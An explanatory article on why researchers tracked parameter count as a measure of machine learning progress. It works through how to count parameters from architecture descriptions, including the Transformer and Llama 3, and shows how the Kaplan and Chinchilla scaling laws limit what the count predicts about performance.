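# Parameter count as a measure of machine learning progress: why it was chosen and where it fails

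## Why parameter count was chosen

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters step by step so that the function's outputs match a set of examples as closely as possible. The number of parameters is the model's parameter count, also called model size and usually written N. A straight line has two parameters, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions or more.

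In June 2021, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the parameter counts of 139 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2021 and used them to track the field's growth. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Sevilla and Villalobos later worked, now hosts their article as *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They could instead have tracked each system's training data, computation or performance. Looking at how these quantities relate in a very small model helps explain why they chose parameters.

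### From a straight line to a neural network

Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* predicts the fuel economy of seven cars from how heavy they are. The model is a line, y′ = b + wx, where x is how heavy the car is in thousands of pounds and y′ is its predicted miles per gallon. The two parameters are the bias b, which sets where the line crosses the vertical axis, and the weight w, which sets the slope. The fitted line has b = 34 and w = −4.6, so the predicted fuel economy of a 4,000-pound car is 34 − 4.6 × 4 = 15.6 miles per gallon.

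The line is slightly off for most of the real cars. A 3,500-pound car got 18 miles per gallon, while the line gives 17.9, and a 3,690-pound car got 15, while the line gives 17.0. Loss is a single number for how large these errors are on average, and the goal of training is to reduce it. A common version squares each error, so that overshoots and undershoots cannot cancel, and then takes the mean. For the seven cars, this loss is about 1.56.

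The seven cars are the training data. Adding more cars does not add parameters. A companion exercise from Google uses 20 cars, and its line still has only two parameters. For language models, the amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the models read and write. Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI* puts three English words at about four tokens, and gives an estimate of 4 billion tokens for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half and 2.30 when p is one tenth.

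A neural network has many more parameters than a line, but they are of the same two kinds, weights and biases. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a bias. It then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and this function has no parameters. An exercise in Google's *Neural networks* starts with three inputs connected directly to one output, which requires three weights and one bias, or four parameters. It then inserts a "hidden" layer of four neurons between the inputs and the output. Each hidden neuron has three weights and a bias, which makes 16 parameters, and the output now has four weights and a bias, which brings the total to 21.

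The remaining quantity is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an online series, compares this count to the distance of a journey, because the time training takes also depends on the hardware, as travel time depends on the vehicle. C can be estimated from N and D in a dense language model, which uses all or nearly all of its parameters on every input. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens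 of training data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with twice the parameters and half the data needs the same number, so N alone does not determine how much computation went into a model.

### The dataset and the case for counting parameters

The collection began as a part-time project. Before the release, Sevilla appealed for help in *Parameter count of ML systems through time*. He asked contributors to supply a citation for each system, its domain (language, vision, games and so on), its main task, its publication date, and a parameter count with enough explanation for others to check it. Contributors needed only to be able to work out the size of a convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, from a description of its architecture. When Sevilla announced the finished dataset and invited more people to join, he described the work as weekly meetings,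 assigned papers and a spreadsheet.

The authors chose notable systems and, by their own description, judged notability subjectively. They considered whether a paper had more than 1,000 citations, whether it had won a paper-of-the-year award or something similar, and whether later papers treated it as seminal. When a paper presented one model in several sizes, they generally recorded the main version or the largest. Most of the entries are neural networks for vision, language or games, but the list also includes older statistical models, support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Of the 139 systems, 114 date from 2000 or later.

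*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made the criteria more explicit and used an enlarged set of 238 models. A model now had to meet at least one of four conditions: more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, an advance on the best previous result in a relevant benchmark or task, or deployment in an important setting such as a widely used search engine. Historical importance still leaves room for judgement, but the deployment condition let in systems that matter because people use them, whatever their academic reputation.

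The 2021 authors hoped to learn how much of the progress in machine learning came from better algorithms and how much from bigger models. Suppose one image classifier makes half as many errors as another from three years earlier. The newer one may have a better design, or it may be the old design with more parameters. If the two are the same size, growth in parameters cannot explain the improvement. The authors found the dataset too noisy for firm conclusions, but they saw weak support for the hypotheses that model size did not jump when deep learning took off in 2011–2012 and that the growth of language models sped up abruptly sometime between 2016 and 2018.

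They explained in one sentence that they used parameter count because previous work indicated that it was important to a model's performance, because it was a proxy for model complexity, and because it was usually readily available or easy to estimate from a description of the architecture. The previous work was the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that a language model's loss falls predictably as parameter count rises, provided that neither data nor compute is the bottleneck.

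Convenience may have mattered more than its place at the end of that sentence suggests. In the earlier appeal, Sevilla called the parameter count "hardly the most important metric" about these systems, but "particularly easy to estimate". He already wanted figures for dataset size and the compute used in training and running the models, and the 2021 article lists training compute and dataset size among the information the authors hoped to add next.

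The article treats training compute and dataset size as arguably more important indicators of the progress that does not come from algorithms. This matters for its own aim, because the newer image classifier in the example above might match the older one in size and still owe its advantage to ten times as many training images, which a list of parameter counts would not show. The article also warns that model size, taken as a measure of complexity, is "hardly comparable across domains or even architectures". For example, a mixture-of-experts model can reach a very high parameter count while using far less compute to train each parameter. Because the dataset spans seven decades, several domains and many architectures, this warning means that parameter count cannot be relied on as a measure of complexity in most of the comparisons a reader of the chart would want to make.

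The sample also leans towards academic papers, recent work, publications in English and systems that the authors found interesting or impressive. The authors tended to include papers that stated parameter counts, especially those on models built to test how large a model could be, so the upper edge of the chart will overrepresent such models. They collected the counts by reading hundreds of papers by hand, so they expected mistakes and offered $5 for each correction or new entry, up to a total of $600.

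### What others had tracked

Villalobos and colleagues knew of no earlier study of trends in the size of published models across architectures. Researchers had, however, tracked several related quantities, each requiring different information.

The 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* plotted the number of neurons in twenty artificial networks, from the perceptron of 1958 to an image-recognition network of 2014, and found that networks had doubled in size roughly every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden layers. Counting neurons was attractive because animals have them too, so the same chart could compare the networks with a leech, a frog and a human. The textbook cautioned that a biological neuron may compute something more complicated than an artificial one.

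Counting neurons, like counting parameters, requires only the network's layout, but the two counts can grow at very different rates. If every neuron in one layer of 1,000 connects to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000, there are a million weights between them. Doubling the size of both layers doubles the number of neurons but quadruples the number of weights. The textbook charted connections per neuron separately to account for this. A neuron count also doesn't apply to models without neurons, such as the line through the seven cars, whereas a parameter count can put that line and a language model on the same scale.

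OpenAI tracked training compute instead. Its *AI and compute* (2018) covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose authors had published enough information for an estimate. It reported a 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI's reasons for choosing compute resembled those of the 2021 authors. It called compute "unusually quantifiable" and considered algorithmic innovation and data difficult to track. It also observed that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance.

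Compute can be measured, but measuring it takes more work than counting parameters. OpenAI preferred to count the operations in the architecture for one training example, then multiply by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. When a paper did not give enough detail for this, the analysts multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips had run at about a third of that speed. Both methods can be applied to AlexNet. It was trained for five to six days on two graphics chips of a model named in the paper, which gives an estimate of 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations). Counting operations directly gave 0.0054.

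The two methods did not always agree that closely. For VGG, another image network, they gave 0.098 and 0.12. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three and confirmed most of its figures with the researchers concerned, but for systems from before 2012 it aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Counting parameters requires no information about chips, training time or passes through the data. Villalobos and colleagues also note that one can usually work out the count from the architecture even when the paper omits it, while estimates of training compute are more uncertain.

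A more direct way to isolate algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and measure how the computation needed to reach it changes. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classification and found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. This method comes closer than any parameter count to measuring what Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón wanted to isolate, but it covers fewer systems. It requires a benchmark that both old and new systems can attempt, along with the amount of computation used in training to reach the chosen score. No such benchmark applies to both a game-playing program from the 1950s and a translation system from 2005.

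### Prediction, complexity and availability

The case for parameter count combines three independent claims: it predicts performance, it measures complexity, and people can obtain it.

Researchers can test whether parameter count predicts performance by training models of different sizes and comparing their losses. The result depends on what else they hold constant, because parameter count alone does not determine performance. Training a network, for example, can raise its performance above chance without changing its parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues therefore limited their stated relationship between parameter count and loss to one family of language models with ample data and compute. The 139 systems in the 2021 dataset differ in task, design and training data as well as size, so that finding does not automatically apply to them.

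Complexity can mean either how rich a set of patterns a model is able to fit or how rich a pattern it has actually fitted. Parameter count can mislead even as a measure of the first. Without the nonlinear function in its neurons, the small network with 21 parameters can fit only the patterns that the original four-parameter model could. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the three inputs plus a constant, and the output is a weighted sum of those sums plus another constant, which simplifies to the original model, y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. With the nonlinear function restored, the same 21 parameters can fit curves and bends. The 2021 article describes the sudden growth in the size of language models as a discontinuity in "model complexity", which assumes that parameter count is a good proxy for complexity and does not distinguish between the two meanings.

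The availability of a parameter count depends on what developers publish and has no bearing on how informative the count is. The dataset is also weak evidence that counts are easy to obtain, because its compilers tended to choose papers in which the counts were easy to find and had trouble getting information on commercial systems. Their claim holds for models with a published architecture, which their selection method favoured.

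## Counting parameters from an architecture description

Many papers describe a model's architecture without stating its parameter count. A reader can calculate the count by working out how many parameters each layer has and adding them up. *Estimation*, part of Epoch AI's database documentation, recommends this method and gives a formula for each common type of layer. If the developers have released code, it can be simpler to load the model and count the parameters with software.

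### Formulas for common layers

In a fully connected layer, such as the hidden layer of the 21-parameter network described earlier, every input has a weight for every neuron.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter covers a square of pixels across all the image's channels, such as red, green and blue. The number of parameters depends on the size and number of the filters, not on the height or width of the image.

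A recurrent layer reads a sequence one item at a time and takes its own previous output as an extra input. Two common variants, the GRU and the LSTM, add gates that control how much the layer keeps from earlier steps. A simple recurrent layer needs one set of weights, a GRU needs three, and an LSTM needs four.

An embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each item in the vocabulary. An attention layer combines information from different tokens. It computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value, and compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value to pass on. Multi-head attention does this several times in parallel and merges the results. It therefore has four weight matrices, one each for the queries, keys, values and merged output.

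| Layer | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, n inputs and m outputs | n × m | m |
| Convolutional, f filters of k × k pixels and c channels | f × k² × c | f |
| Simple recurrent, n inputs and m outputs | (n + m) × m | m |
| GRU | 3 × (n + m) × m | 3m |
| LSTM | 4 × (n + m) × m | 4m |
| Embedding, v items with w numbers each | v × w | none |
| Multi-head attention, width w, h heads of size d | 4 × w × h × d | 3hd + w, if the model uses them |

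A network described in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* combines three of these types. Its input is sequences of 400 × 400 pixel images with five channels. The convolutional layer has 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, with 2,000 weights and 16 biases in total. Its output goes into an LSTM with 640,000 inputs and 256 outputs, which has about 655.6 million parameters. A final fully connected layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs has 2,570 parameters. Almost all the parameters are in the LSTM because it has separate weights for every input, while the convolutional layer reuses its 2,000 weights across the whole image. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs as the convolutional layer would need 512 billion weights.

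The formula table in that article mistakenly gives a convolutional layer k × k × c biases instead of one per filter. For this network, that means 125 biases instead of 16, a negligible difference.

### The large Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture on which most large language models build. The paper's model translates text, using a six-layer encoder to process the source sentence and a six-layer decoder to produce the translation. The large version represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. Each attention sublayer has 16 heads of size 64. Each layer also has a feed-forward sublayer made of two fully connected layers. The first expands the 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and the second reduces them to 1,024 again.

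The weights in each sublayer follow from these settings:

- Attention: 4 × 1,024 × 16 × 64 = 4,194,304
- Feed-forward: 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 8,388,608

An encoder layer has one attention sublayer and one feed-forward sublayer, which together have about 12.6 million weights. A decoder layer has a second attention sublayer, which uses the encoder's output, so it has about 16.8 million. Six layers of each have 176.2 million weights in total.

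English and German share a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model needs a table of 37,000 × 1,024 parameters to convert source tokens into numbers, target tokens into numbers, and the decoder's output into a score for each possible next token. Vaswani and colleagues used the same table for all three, so it counts once and adds 37.9 million parameters. The total is 214.0 million, compared with the 213 million they reported.

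This total leaves out the 61,440 biases in the feed-forward sublayers and the parameters of layer normalization, a rescaling step that follows each sublayer and has two parameters for each of the 1,024 numbers. According to the online notes *Counting the number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), an encoder layer has two of these steps and a decoder layer has three, which makes another 61,440 parameters across the model. Including both items raises the total to only 214.2 million. Word-order information adds no parameters, because Vaswani and colleagues generated it from fixed sine and cosine functions.

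Closing the remaining gap of roughly 1.2 million would take a vocabulary of about 36,000, slightly below the paper's approximate figure of 37,000. For the smaller "base" model, the same method gives 63 million parameters against a reported 65 million, and closing that gap would take a vocabulary of about 41,000. Both models used the same vocabulary, so its size cannot explain both differences. The cause is unclear, but neither difference exceeds about 3%.

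A reader can test the layer formulas without knowing the vocabulary size. Vaswani and colleagues also trained versions of the base model with two, four and eight layers in each half, and reported 36, 50 and 80 million parameters. Going from two layers to eight adds 44 million parameters. The vocabulary table is the same size in both versions, so the whole increase comes from the six added encoder layers and six added decoder layers, for which the formulas give 44.0 million.

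The base model is half as wide as the large one, at 512, so each of its layers has a quarter as many parameters. According to the online article *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*, almost all the parameters in large models of this kind are attention and feed-forward weights, and their number grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width. The vocabulary table grows only in proportion to the width, so it is a larger share of a small model. It holds 30% of the base model's parameters and 18% of the large one's.

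Newer models depart from the 2017 design in ways that change the parameter count. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* counts the parameters of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using its published configuration file. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Its feed-forward sublayers have three matrices instead of two, its 64 query heads share only eight key and value heads, and it has separate vocabulary tables for input and output. The feed-forward weights come to 56.4 billion, the attention weights to 12.1 billion and the vocabulary tables to 2.1 billion, for a total of about 70.6 billion. Applying the 2017 design, with its fourfold expansion in the feed-forward sublayers, to the same width, depth and vocabulary would give about 65.5 billion, which is 7% too low.

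### Errors that cancel

Epoch AI's documentation has its own worked example for the large Transformer, which gives 2.1 × 10⁸ parameters. The documentation describes this as matching the reported 213 million, but the parts of its calculation differ greatly from those above.

| Part of the model | Count from the paper's settings | Epoch AI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention sublayers | 75.5 million | 22.4 million |
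| 12 feed-forward sublayers | 100.7 million | 100.7 million |
| Vocabulary tables | 37.9 million | 92.2 million |
| Total before rounding the parts | 214.0 million | 215.2 million |

The attention figure is too low because the example uses 64, the size of each head's output, as the input width. Each head takes in all 1,024 numbers. The formula is correct, and with an input width of 1,024 it gives 4.2 million parameters per sublayer instead of 1.2 million. Over 18 sublayers, the example undercounts by 53.1 million parameters.

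The vocabulary figure is 54.3 million parameters too high because the example counts three separate tables where the model has one. The example also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000, which makes each table somewhat too small and partly offsets the excess. The vocabulary error and the other error are each about a quarter of the model's size, but they nearly cancel, so the total changes by only 1.2 million.

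Correcting only one of the mistakes would make the total much less accurate. Fixing only the attention sublayers would give 268 million, and fixing only the vocabulary would give 161 million. Someone who found one mistake might reasonably conclude from the new total that the correction was wrong.

A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a count is right. Comparing versions of a model that differ in one setting, as with the two-layer and eight-layer Transformers, is a better test because it isolates one part of the calculation. An older manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, told reviewers to check whether a model was much larger or smaller than its peers but did not require them to redo every calculation. That check can catch a misplaced zero, but it would not flag this example.

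The same mistake about input width appears in Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train the Transformer, but no other error offsets it there. The extra embedding tables don't add operations, because looking up a row takes essentially no arithmetic. Correcting the width raises the published estimate by about a third, from 7.0 × 10¹⁸ to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

### Deciding what to record

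Two people can calculate correctly and still record different parameter counts for the same model if they define parameters differently. Epoch AI's *Records* defines the parameter count as the number of learnable parameters, which for neural networks means weights and biases. Under this definition, shared weights count once however many times the model uses them, because training adjusts a single set of numbers. Numbers supplied by a fixed formula, such as the Transformer's sine and cosine position values, don't count. The learned position values that Vaswani and colleagues tried instead do count, though they produced translations of almost the same quality.

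Frozen weights are harder to classify. Developers often adapt a trained model to a new task while holding its original weights fixed. One common method places an adapter, made of two thin matrices, beside each of the original matrices and trains only the adapters. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, an adapter might consist of a 1,024 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1,024 matrix, with 16,384 parameters between them. Adapters for all 72 attention matrices in the large Transformer would add about 1.2 million parameters.

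The size of the adapted model could then be given as 1.2 million, 214 million or 215 million parameters. The smallest figure is the number of parameters adjusted in the latest round of training. The largest is the number a computer has to store, and Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* emphasises using the count to estimate memory. If the developers add the product of each pair of thin matrices to the original matrix, the model returns to its original size of 214 million.

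When tracking model size, it makes sense to record the full model and note separately how many parameters the latest training adjusted, because the original weights also came from training, even if an earlier developer did it. Software usually follows this convention. NeuroBench's *Parameter Count*, part of the documentation for a set of benchmarks, defines the count as whatever a standard function in the PyTorch library returns, which includes frozen weights and counts shared weights once. Epoch AI's database has separate fields for the base model and for the compute used in fine-tuning, so a user can tell an adapted model from one trained from scratch.

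Parameter counts also differ because some researchers leave out embedding parameters when they fit scaling laws, and the published table of DeepMind's Chinchilla models is compatible with more than one count.

A database also needs a rule for models that come in several sizes. The 2021 dataset generally included the main or largest version. By 2022, Villalobos and colleagues included only the largest model from each paper, which left out some mid-sized models such as the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. Epoch AI later kept smaller versions in the database but marked them for exclusion from statistical analysis, so that one architecture would not count several times. Its current rule, given in *Inclusion*, is to prefer the version trained with the most compute and to add others if they are notable in their own right.

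The version trained with the most compute may not be the largest. In guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimated the training compute of several unnamed small models. One with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Another with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²². If both belonged to one family, choosing the largest model would give a parameter count more than six times as high as choosing the model with the most compute. A growth trend that includes entries chosen by both rules could partly reflect the change of rule.

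### How often the count is available

The 2021 authors wrote that parameter counts were usually available or easy to estimate from a description. Epoch AI's database, listed in its *AI scaling* as updated on 24 November 2026, has a parameter count for 2,377 of its 3,731 models (64%) and a training compute figure for 1,429 (38%).

This supports a modest version of the claim, that parameter counts are available for most models and much more often than compute figures. More than a third of the entries still have no count. The percentage combines counts that developers reported with counts that Epoch AI worked out, so it doesn't show how easy the estimates were. A blank field doesn't prove that the count is impossible to find, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the database is limited by what developers make public. Leading developers now often withhold both the count and the architecture.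 The percentage mainly describes recent work, because Epoch AI's coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010.

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each database entry. The grades originally described how many assumptions an estimate required, but Epoch AI redefined them as numerical ranges in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. It now aims for a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value for an entry marked "Confident", a factor of 10 for "Likely" and a factor of about 31 for "Speculative".

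These grades are a poor guide to how certain a parameter count is. Each entry has one grade for its parameter count, training compute and dataset size, and the grade describes the least certain of the three, which is typically compute. An entry with an exact parameter count can therefore be graded "Speculative". "Confident" is also a loose standard for a count taken from an architecture, since all the totals for the Transformer above, including 161 million and 268 million, are well within a factor of 3 of the right answer.

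Compute is harder to work out than parameter count because the architecture alone does not determine it. The hardware method, which OpenAI used for some systems, requires the number and type of chips, the training time and the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Developers seldom publish all of this. Epoch AI has the type of hardware for 1,199 models, the number of chips for 860, the training time for 558, and utilization in its preferred form for 63. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers to report their compute usage consistently.

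For the Transformer, whether the two methods agree depends partly on the utilization the analyst assumes. Vaswani and colleagues trained the large model for 3.5 days on eight chips and assumed that each chip sustained 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If 9.5 trillion was closer to the chips' peak speed, the true number is lower. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. At 40%, the estimate is 9.2 × 10¹⁸, close to the corrected operation count. At 30%, it is 6.9 × 10¹⁸, close to the count that contains the mistake.

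The other method counts operations directly. For a dense language model, this usually means using C ≈ 6ND, which requires the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. For the large Transformer, 214 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens on each side of the translation give about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A 7% error in the parameter count, like the one from applying the 2017 design to Llama 3 70B, would cause a 7% error in the compute estimate.

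This shortcut counts about two operations per parameter for each token the model processes, and it fails when a layer reuses its weights. The convolutional layer in Epoch AI's image example applies each of its 2,000 weights at 40,000 positions, so it performs about 160 million operations per image, or 80,000 per weight. Epoch AI's article gives about a trillion operations for this layer, which is 6,400 times too high because the calculation uses the image's dimensions where the formula in the article's table uses the filter's.

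When the necessary details are public, the two methods can agree well. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for training Llama 2 70B, an earlier open-weight model. Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10²³ operations from the hardware, assuming 40% utilization, and 8.4 × 10²³, about 9% more, from the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. In a wider comparison, Epoch AI found the two methods differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

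The European Commission lets developers use either method to determine whether their models cross the AI Act's compute thresholds, and asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. Under the *Model Documentation Form* in the accompanying code of practice, the EU's AI Office can request the total parameter count to at least two significant figures. Companies that integrate the model into their own products receive only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters, and no compute figure.

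## Predicting performance from the count

People usually want to know a model's parameter count because they hope to infer how well it performs. For this, the 2021 authors relied on experiments from 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues. In 2022, a larger set of experiments showed that the count predicts little unless one also knows the amount of training data. Researchers have since corrected the formulas from both studies, and developers no longer follow the advice in either, but the two results still explain when the count predicts performance well.

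### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving embedding parameters out of the count. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For models with ample data and enough training to have almost stopped improving, the loss on unseen text followed a formula with one variable:

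L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula is a power law, so multiplying the parameter count by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5%, and increasing them tenfold cuts it by 16%. The formula gives a loss of 4.02 for a model with 1 million parameters and 2.38 for one with 1 billion. These absolute values hold only for the team's vocabulary, because splitting text into tokens differently changes the loss per token.

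For a given N, the rest of the architecture made little difference to the loss in this family of models. A Transformer with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 has about 1.3 billion parameters outside its embeddings, and one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. Their losses were within 3% of each other. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, departed clearly from the trend. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and still fell with size.

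For large models with limited data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar law in D, with an exponent of 0.095, and then combined the two:

L(N, D) = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

With 23 billion tokens, this formula predicts a loss of 2.43 for 1 billion parameters, 2.19 for 10 billion and 2.11 for 100 billion. With that much data, it predicts that no model of any size will get below 2.09. The team estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to keep data from becoming the limit.

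They also worked out how to spend a growing compute budget. With ten times the compute, their results favoured a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The advice was based on the finding that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which made it efficient to train a very large model and stop early. Developers largely followed it, and their models grew each year while training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

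### Chinchilla and the second variable

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data.

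"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in several ways. One method was to train models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and record which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix the compute at one of nine levels and vary the model size, training smaller models on more tokens. At each level, the loss fell as the models grew, reached a minimum and then rose again. Models larger than the one at the minimum did worse because the fixed compute left them with too few training tokens.

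The remaining method was to fit a formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect model can't always predict which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is from training on a finite number of tokens. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term and adding tokens shrinks only the third, so neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other.

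All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, was trained on about one. The results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues partly because the two teams counted different parameters.

The fitted formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 runs from the published chart by reading the colour of each dot. They found that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the other two methods and the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used. The fitting software had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. Rounding made things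 worse: printing the exponent β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla scaling law implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the original paper's other two methods. The individual constants are still uncertain. For example, the standard error of B, the coefficient on the data term, is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The original paper reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

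Later work has mostly supported the ratio while improving on the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, repeated the fit with three interpretations of the models' parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. *Skaling* (2026) introduces a formula that, on one large grid of training runs, predicted the performance of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. For runs far outside the fitted range in both model size and amount of data, the two formulas were about equally accurate.

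### Gopher and Chinchilla compared

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2024 fit can be applied to both:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
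| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Having a quarter of the parameters raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.031, but the additional data lowers it by 0.057, for a net reduction of 0.026. That is slightly less than the standard error of E, but E is the same for both models, so its uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison. With the uncorrected constants from 2022, the net reduction is 0.046.

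The result does not depend on Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget either. Gopher used 5.0 × 10²³ operations and Chinchilla 5.9 × 10²³, by the estimate C ≈ 6ND. Cutting Chinchilla's data to 1.2 trillion tokens would make the compute budgets equal, and its predicted loss would still be only 1.978.

The formula of Kaplan and colleagues wrongly ranks Gopher ahead of Chinchilla. With the constants above, and ignoring the small share of embedding parameters, it predicts a loss of 1.71 for Gopher and 1.74 for Chinchilla. In experiments, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

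Applying the 2024 fit to the other large models Hoffmann and colleagues listed shows why parameter count had looked like such a good guide until then.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.045 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.009 |
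| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.008 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.000 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.995 |

The losses in the table are predictions for models of the given sizes trained with DeepMind's methods and data, not the losses their developers measured. All six models are larger than any used in the fit. Among the five older models, larger models have lower predicted losses. Four of the five were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, so the five differed mainly in size. Chinchilla is the smallest model in the table and has the lowest predicted loss. To match it with only 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times the compute.

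Since then, the relationship between model size and training data has become even less fixed. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a developer also pays for every answer the model produces, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the shift to the surge in demand after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

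Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same parameter count, but Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, which raised the tokens per parameter from 29 to more than 200. For models of this size, the 2024 fit gives losses of 1.965 and 1.930, a larger gap than the one between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Benchmark scores across model families

Parameter count predicts loss well within one family of models trained with the same recipe on matched amounts of data. Comparisons of published models rarely meet these conditions, and the people making them usually care more about test scores than about loss. Test scores do not rise steadily as loss falls. On a multiple-choice test, a model with a high loss scores close to chance, and making it somewhat larger may not raise its score. As loss falls further, scores rise and then level off near the maximum. The same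 improvement in loss can therefore produce a large gain on one benchmark and none on another.

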